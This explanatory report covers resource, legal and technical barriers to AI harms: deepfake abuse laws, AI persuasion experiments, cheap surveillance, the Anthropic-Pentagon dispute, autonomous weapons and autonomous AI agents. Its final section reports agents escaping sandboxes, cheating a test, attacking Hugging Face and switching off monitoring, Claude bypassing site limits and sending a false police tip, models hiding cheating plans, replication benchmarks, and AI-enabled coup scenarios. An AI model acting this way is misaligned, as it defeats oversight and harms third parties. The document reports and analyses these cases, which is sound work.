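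AI-generated material still accounts for a small share of reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse in 2025, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts the total number of confirmed reports of abuse images at 312,030. A single report can cover many images, so these numbers don't give AI's share of the images themselves.

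Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

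The difficulty of reaching a large audience gives little protection against sexual deepfakes. A fake video of a politician has to reach many voters before it can affect an election, but a fake nude of a schoolgirl can harm her if it is shared in one group chat, and a blackmailer may not need to send it to anyone except her.

Norms seem to restrain most people. The child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, while 2 per cent admitted making one of somebody else. Some who denied making one will have lied, and many of the others may never have wanted to. Still, almost all of them had a phone and photographs of their classmates, so a lack of means didn't hold them back. Because each image takes a minute to make, even a small minority can hurt a lot of people.

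### What the laws require

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required online platforms to give victims a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

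The FTC began with letters to 12 companies whose tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The letters concerned the companies' apparent lack of a process for victims to request removal, because this part of the Take It Down Act regulates what platforms host and doesn't ban the tools. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, also reports the first seizures of website domains under it.

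Nobody has yet shown that the Act has reduced the number of images. The IWF's figures for the first half of 2026 cover the whole world and include only six weeks in which the removal duty applied. Two days is fast for a legal process, but an image can spread through a school before then, and a platform cannot delete copies that people have saved and passed on privately. Platforms may also remove lawful images by complying with doubtful requests, because they face a large fine for leaving an image up and usually no penalty for taking a lawful one down.

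British law intervenes earlier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Britain has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The IWF wants the government to make companies test every model before release. It has also welcomed a move to let designated bodies test models, because a tester who produced an illegal image could otherwise be committing a crime.

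Britain also has the clearest evidence of enforcement. The National Crime Agency says police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. These arrests make punishment a more credible threat than it is for most online fraud, though the figure doesn't show how many of those people used AI.

A 2024 directive on violence against women gives European Union members until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that amendments to the AI Act would also ban nudification apps from December 2026. That would be one of the broadest bans on the tools themselves, but it is too new to have produced results. In March, the IWF was still calling for the EU to criminalise AI-generated child sexual abuse material in all its forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’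 of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

Bans on sexual deepfake tools can be hard to draft. Minnesota passed one, and the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks people who use such apps deserve to be shunned, but he considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. He argues that norms against using the apps are still forming and that a bad law won't speed this up. Even a well-drafted ban mainly affects companies that offer an app or a website, and does much less to stop someone who already has an open-weight image model on a private computer.

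### Arguing with 77,000 people

AI has made political messages almost free to write, and several large experiments in 2025 tested how well they persuade people. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A conversation moved their opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than a short written message from the same model, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

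The results show that tailoring each message to the reader's personality added very little persuasive effect, which casts doubt on a popular fear about AI. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it well raised it by up to 27 per cent, mostly because these models made more factual claims. They also got more of their facts wrong. The most persuasive combination moved people by nearly 16 points. Persuasion training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading closed one, so the ability is unlikely to stay with a few companies.

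Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about issues, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot two months before the 2024 election. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect is about four times the measured effect of American campaign advertisements. The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants).

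A shift of a few points on an attitude scale does not mean that a few per cent of votes would change. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to open a chatbot and keep talking to it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen them. The paper estimates that changing one voter's mind would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people.

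At those rates, persuading 10,000 voters would cost roughly $500,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million. The saving is modest even though the writing has become nearly free, because most of the money goes to reaching voters. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary campaigning is still much easier to expand, since a campaign can buy more television time but has no comparable way to buy more conversations.

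### Who sees the fakes?

Studies of real propaganda also suggest that the audience is the main limit on persuasion. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world. Half of them were not meant to deceive voters, such as a campaign's translations of its candidate's speeches. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They conclude that political misinformation depends mainly on demand, meaning people's willingness to believe and share claims that suit their side. A crude fake or a mislabelled old photograph often satisfies that demand as well as a deepfake.

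The Internet Research Agency's expensive campaign is a good test because it already had the writers that AI now replaces. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that about 1,500 Americans could have seen in their feeds with their answers to repeated surveys. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of it reached people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. If hundreds of paid staff couldn't reach undecided voters, cheaper writing wouldn't have helped the agency reach them either.

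This evidence is limited because Kapoor and Narayanan could examine only fakes that somebody had found, and the study of the Russian campaign covered one platform in one election. A cheap fake could still matter in a very close race or in the last hours before a vote, when there is no time to correct it.

Finding an audience is also a barrier only for people who don't already have one. The experiments had to recruit participants, but a great many people now ask chatbots questions every day without being paid. A company that runs a popular chatbot could change how the chatbot discusses an election, and a government with power over the company could order the change. Neither would need to buy attention. Under the sorting test, little would stop them except rules and the fear of losing customers who noticed.

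### When effort kept the numbers down

Fraud and propaganda are meant to do harm. Some other uses of easily produced text are legal and may be welcome, but they overload institutions that depended on writing being hard work.

Some of this is simply more of the same. In an early draft of *Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2023) call that case "scale is more": a thousand privacy violations do a thousand times the harm of one. In what they call "scale is different", the problem itself changes, and this can happen in four ways:

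- An activity may start to affect other people. Data about some people can reveal patterns that a company then uses against others.
- Large numbers can create a new problem. A few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but enough of them make it unusable.
- Scale can undermine an old assumption about costs. Copying down public information looks harmless until software does it for everyone at once.
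- Remedies can stop working. Suing over one lie may be worthwhile, but suing over millions of automated ones is futile.

McKenna and Hartzog don't think an activity always needs more regulation when it becomes common, because people may adapt to it and suffer less from each instance. For example, families that expect cloned voices may learn to hang up and ring back. INTERPOL is less hopeful, and thinks AI has made traditional warnings about fraud largely ineffective.

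The volume of job applications has already grown enough to change recruitment. In 2024, members of Britain's Institute of Student Employers received an average of 140 applications for each graduate job, 59 per cent more than the year before. LinkedIn said in 2025 that applications on its site had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year. A weak job market explains some of this, since people who can't find work apply for more jobs, so the figures don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

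The applications also carry less information than they used to, which hurts employers even if they have time to read every letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on a freelancing website. Before AI could write them, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, and employers rightly took it as a sign that the applicant would do good work. Once AI wrote the letters, a tailored letter largely stopped being a sign of good work. In the paper's simulation of a market where letters reveal nothing, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

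Research funders have had similar trouble, and at least one has capped applications now that writing them takes less effort. The US National Institutes of Health found that some scientists had submitted more than 40 applications in one round, apparently with AI's help. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher.

The evidence of a flood is weaker for courts. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that AI will bring a larger share of disputes to trial by making trials cheaper. In an invented example, a plaintiff claiming $10,000 believes she has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the defendant believes she has a 50 per cent chance. If a trial costs each of them $2,000, she will accept any settlement above $5,000 and he will pay up to $7,000, so they can agree. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, she wants at least $6,500 and he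 will pay no more than $5,500, so they go to trial.

AI also makes it cheaper to write thorough contracts, which prevent some disputes. Thompson therefore expects the clearest increase in cases where no contract exists, such as accidents and defamation, but he offers no caseload figures to test this. One related burden has certainly grown, because judges and opposing lawyers have to check citations that AI may have invented one by one. By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with citations or other material invented by AI.

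Thompson points out that overwhelmed courts could raise their filing fees or tighten the conditions for bringing a case. Either would restore some of the barrier that AI had removed. Higher fees would deter people with weak claims, but also people with good claims and little money, who may have only just become able to sue because of cheap legal help.

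## What limits surveillance and the use of force by states?

A government has most of what the attackers in the earlier cases lacked. It can buy chips, run laboratories and hire experts, and it writes the laws that would punish anyone else. But watching a whole population or controlling a city by force has always required many willing people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 150,000 informers. Keeping them took money or effort, and any of them might have refused an order or warned a friend.

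Labour and cooperation have therefore been the main resource barriers for states. The effect of cheaper labour is clearest for surveillance, because two researchers have calculated the cost.

### The price of following one car

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but they gave different reasons. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks used to take a large team, so the police did it only in unusually important cases.

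Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated the cost of following a car from salaries and published prices in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $50 per working hour. To follow a car through a city unnoticed, the FBI needs about five cars with an agent in each, so that one can pick up the target whichever way it turns. At $50 an hour for each agent and $5 for each car, the total is $275 an hour.

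Tracking someone with a GPS device for 28 days costs 36 cents an hour. Two agents spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. Phone companies already know roughly where their customers' phones are. In 2009, Sprint charged the police $30 a month per person for this information, or about 4 cents an hour.

| Method | 28 days | Per hour | Times cheaper than five cars |
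|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 | – |
| Radio beeper and one car | $70,760 | $105 | 2.6 |
| Phone (T-Mobile) | $2,800 | $4.17 | 66 |
| Phone (AT&T) | $800 | $1.19 | 231 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 | 770 |
| Phone (Sprint) | $30 | $0.04 | 6,160 |

Dividing the rounded hourly figures instead of the totals gives nearly 7,000 for the last row. The beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in the car, saved relatively little because two agents still had to drive behind the car. The large savings came when nobody had to follow it.

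At the time of the ruling, the FBI had 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, but it had only 13,785.

### A tenfold fall as a legal test

Bankston and Soltani draw on Surden's idea that practical difficulty can protect people the way a legal right does. They propose a test for when judges should replace that protection if new technology removes it. Under their test, if a new surveillance technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment applies. The police would then usually need a warrant.

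The test fits the Supreme Court's record fairly well. In 1983 the Court let police use a beeper to follow a suspect on public roads without a warrant, and using a beeper is only 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars. Over 28 days, GPS tracking is almost 300 times cheaper than using a beeper. The test also avoids relying on how much privacy people expect, which falls as they get used to cameras.

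Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, and the result can depend on how long the police watch. GPS is about 11 times cheaper than a beeper over one day, which just meets the test, but only six times cheaper over 12 hours on the same assumptions, which does not. This fits Alito's view that short-term tracking was acceptable, but a slightly cheaper way of fitting the device would change how long tracking must last to meet the test.

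Gradual change is a bigger problem for the test. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive fivefold falls in cost would not trigger the test, although together they make surveillance 25 times cheaper. Police might also object that the test penalises efficiency. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

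In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's past phone locations. The majority noted how cheaply police could get this data, but the Court has not adopted the tenfold test.

### Who reads it all?

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of obtaining a person's locations but not the cost of reviewing them, which was the larger obstacle for a government that wanted to watch everyone. A month of coordinates means little until somebody works out that the person visits a clinic on Tuesdays and a union office on Fridays. Cameras had the same limitation, because most footage went unwatched.

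AI can now do much of that reading. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, estimates that having a Google model analyse video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated that the model could describe all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68.

A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it once would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts and, at an FBI agent's $50 an hour, would cost $12 million a day. At 10 cents an hour, software costs $24,000 a day, or just under $9 million a year. A guard earns less than an agent and can watch several screens, so the real saving is smaller than 500-fold, but it would have to be more than fifty times smaller to fall below Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold.

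The cost is probably still falling. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of other tasks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If the cost of video analysis falls at the same rate, analysis that costs 10 cents now would cost one or two cents in a year.

Automated surveillance still needs some human labour because software makes errors. Suppose that software reads the messages of 100 million people to find 1,000 who are planning violence. It catches all of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. Investigators then receive about 101,000 names, and 99 per cent of those people have done nothing. Police who have to convince a judge must pay somebody to check the names. This limit protects people least in the countries where they need it most, because a government that is content to detain people on suspicion can skip the checking.

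### What the law still forbids

Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance*, a short summary of the research, concludes that as the cost of surveillance approaches zero, people will have "only outdated laws" to protect them. American law is stricter about some ways of getting data than about others. *Carpenter* concerned records that the police had demanded from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information, which they gather from apps and advertising networks, and government agencies can buy it as any company can. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

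Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* connects these purchases to the government's use of AI. An agency with a few hundred analysts could make only limited use of a broker's file of a hundred million phones. If a model can link that file to photographs, posts and public records, the agency can learn what once required a warrant and a surveillance team, without taking any single step that the law clearly forbids.

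Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that few laws limit what the American government may do with AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Where courts cannot overrule the government, people have had little protection except the cost of surveillance and force.

### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, publicly disputed whether existing law is enough. The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

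American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans were only rules, because Anthropic could not see what the defence department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

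In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead treating Claude as essential and using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it.

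The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the law already prevented. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the bans were unnecessary, and the real issue was whether a supplier could have a veto over the armed forces. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei answered that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

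Both claims can be true, because "mass surveillance" covers several different practices. Wiretapping millions of Americans in the United States without court approval is illegal, but buying their location data and having a model analyse it may be legal. If it is, a contract for all lawful uses would permit it.

Anthropic's main argument on weapons was about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans.

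Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them.

Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also noted that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models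 shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, and neither settles whether it may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale or to kill without a human decision. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another supplier, and it has. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks, according to Just Security. OpenAI's earlier deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". A supplier's contract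 can thus restrain a government only while the government needs that supplier. With eight others available, and open-weight models for anyone who wants to avoid contracts, the main restraint is the law.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Using force also takes labour, even with unmanned weapons. In 2011 the US Air Force needed more than 150 people, including pilots, mechanics and video analysts, to keep one Predator drone flying around the clock. Software can take over much of the flying and video analysis, but people still have to repair the aircraft.

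People who carry out force can also refuse to. Suppose that a plot to seize power needs n people, and that each of them has a probability q of refusing or of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot holds together is

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of defecting (q), a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance that nobody defects. If machines do the work of 90 of them and the other ten are no more loyal than before, the chance rises to 60 per cent.

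Soldiers decide whether to obey partly by watching each other, so refusals tend either to spread or not to happen at all. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him, and other commanders obeyed. The need for cooperation is therefore a real barrier, but a government with enough units to choose from can sometimes overcome it.

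Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this barrier, the need for other people's cooperation, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train such loyalty into systems that the armed forces later buy. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist it. Amodei expresses similar fears about governments in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a future AI that can work alone on a task for days or weeks and that its owner can run in millions of copies. A ruler with such an AI would not need human clerks and analysts to cooperate.

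The best reason to doubt that states will soon replace soldiers with machines is the hardware they would need. An AI model cannot occupy a parliament building by itself, and a machine army would need factories, technicians, and budgets that legislators approve every year. The people who would lose their power to refuse orders would have to help build their replacements, and they could see this coming. The need for hardware is fully a resource barrier, since it would remain even if the constitution lapsed.

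The need for human cooperation may protect less than it seems to. Officials can approve each purchase of military AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving soldiers' lives or keeping up with a rival, without joining any plot. A ruler also doesn't have to replace the whole army, because cheap surveillance could identify the officers most likely to refuse orders, and the ruler could post them elsewhere beforehand. For now, the cooperation barrier still looks strong where force depends on soldiers or police in the streets, but it is much weaker for surveillance and cyberattacks, which are carried out on computers.

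Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and they want governments to buy it from several independent suppliers. These measures would replace part of a resource barrier with one created on purpose. The objection that persuaded the appeals court applies here too, because a model that can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Armies already accept this risk with people, and American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. A contract for "all lawful uses" puts no such duty on the model and leaves whoever gives the orders to judge whether they are legal.

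### Two years to write rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. No treaty specifically bans them, but the laws of war apply, so whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive harm to civilians. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each attack.

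At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, The Brussels Times, 2026). They did not settle whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

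The states that resisted are among those best able to build the weapons, so a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that have less to give up. Even a treaty that included them would be hard to verify. Inspectors can weigh and seal plutonium, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after an inspection.

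## What limits AI systems that act on their own?

An AI agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, though nobody had asked them to. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, picks its own targets only after somebody has sent it out to attack.

The sorting test needs a small change for AI systems that act on their own, because laws apply to people and companies, not programs. The question becomes what the system would still lack if it ignored every instruction from its developer. An instruction to stay inside a test environment is a rule, which the system can break. Cutting the system off from the internet, or from passwords and access keys, is a built barrier. The resource barrier is what the system needs to keep running: chips, money to pay for them, and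 accounts with a bank and a cloud company.

While an AI system runs on its developer's machines, the developer pays for the resources it needs. Resource barriers limit the system only when it tries to run somewhere else.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, and Greenblatt to the research group Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports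 that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents worked out how to cheat on a hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). Hugging Face believed the agents had come for the test's answers, but Cotra pointed out in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they kept coordinating after finding the answers. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

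Two built barriers failed in the Hugging Face breach: the sandboxes didn't keep the agents off the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch their escape in time. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and somebody had alerted the FBI. The agents had also gone far beyond their task, so whatever rules OpenAI had set them failed too. No resource barrier stopped them, because OpenAI was supplying the computing power.

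OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Restricting who can buy a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does not protect against an accident like this, which happened before there were any customers.

OpenAI said afterwards that it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. It also said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. These changes mostly repair the built barriers. According to Axios, researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

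A later disclosure supports them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Unlike a vault that holds plutonium, a software barrier may weaken every time the model it contains gets better at software.

### Claude on real websites

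Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes smaller acts, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect.

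In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty.

This was mostly a failure of rules. Anthropic had deliberately given Claude live internet access and relied on it to stop when it met a restriction, but in most of the cases Claude found a way around it. Some of the restrictions were also technical barriers, but weak ones of the kind websites use to discourage ordinary visitors.

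Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This replaced a rule with a technical barrier. The barrier probably works for tests, though it makes them less realistic, but it can't work for most products, because people buy agents to book, order and look things up on real websites. There, the company still has to rely on the model's training and on monitoring.

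Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September, which also happened during tests. A model in a test might act harmfully because it mistakes the real world for a simulation. To examine this, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but still took offensive actions. However, each of those incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never hid what it had done and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such offensive actions are unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

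After those incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent test transcripts and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but it did find that staff had made mistakes in setting up the sandboxes and that models had used some of them.

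### Could a model pay its own way?

The agents in both disclosures depended on their developers' computers, and a developer can switch those off. A system that could support itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early METR study, named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it if it can do four things without help:

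- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn the money into computing power;
- install its own weights on new machines and improve itself;
- notice when a plan is failing and switch to another.

The definition leaves out escape from the developer, because somebody might leak or steal the weights. Escape is also unnecessary for open-weight models, since anyone can put a copy on a rented server.

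In 2023, METR tested four simple agents on 12 tasks related to operating independently, and they completed only the easiest. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks covering getting money and computing power, copying model weights and staying in operation. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. It could rent cloud servers, but models struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies use and to set up copies that would keep running. By December 2025, AISI was reporting that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

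A system that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of operating on its own. If it needed all four of METR's abilities and had an independent 60 per cent chance of managing each one, it would manage all four 13 per cent of the time. But software can make many attempts, and with 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. The real figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places.

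These tests mostly use imitation banks and websites, and no one tries to shut the system down. They measure whether a model can support itself when told to, not whether it would try without being told. They also test single agents, whereas the agents in July pooled their work. The scores are a year or more old and come from models much weaker than today's.

The tests also leave out people who might help the model. A model that can't pass an identity check needs only one person willing to pass it on the model's behalf. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal because it amused him, and its creator handled the practical side. The shortage of accounts is partly a limit set by rules, because banks and cloud companies have to know their customers. A willing human partner can get around it immediately.

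### What can a court take from a program?

In Becker's formula, punishment deters only offenders who value something a court can take away. An AI agent trying to score well on a test has no money or freedom to lose, and it may not even recognize that a law applies.

Shutting an agent down is the nearest equivalent to prison. It stops that agent, but the threat of it is an unreliable deterrent. An agent pursuing a task might behave well to avoid a shutdown, or it might hide what it is doing. If a thousand copies share the task, shutting down one has little effect.

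Developers can also retrain a model after it misbehaves. Retraining changes what the model tends to do, so it works more like a norm a person has absorbed than like a fine. It also depends on developers catching the misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

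In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a more radical answer. They would let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems had something to lose and a reason to cooperate. But a system also needs its own money to run without its developer, so the reform would lower the resource barrier in order to create a deterrent.

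Liability instead punishes the developer, which does have money. Suppose that properly isolating a test costs $3 million, and that without isolation the test has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would isolate the test. But if only one accident in five came to light, the company would expect to pay $2 million, and skipping the isolation would be cheaper. Courts could correct this by awarding more than the damage done, or the law could require companies to report their accidents.

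### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes his reasoning: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in law means interference with rights a whole community shares.

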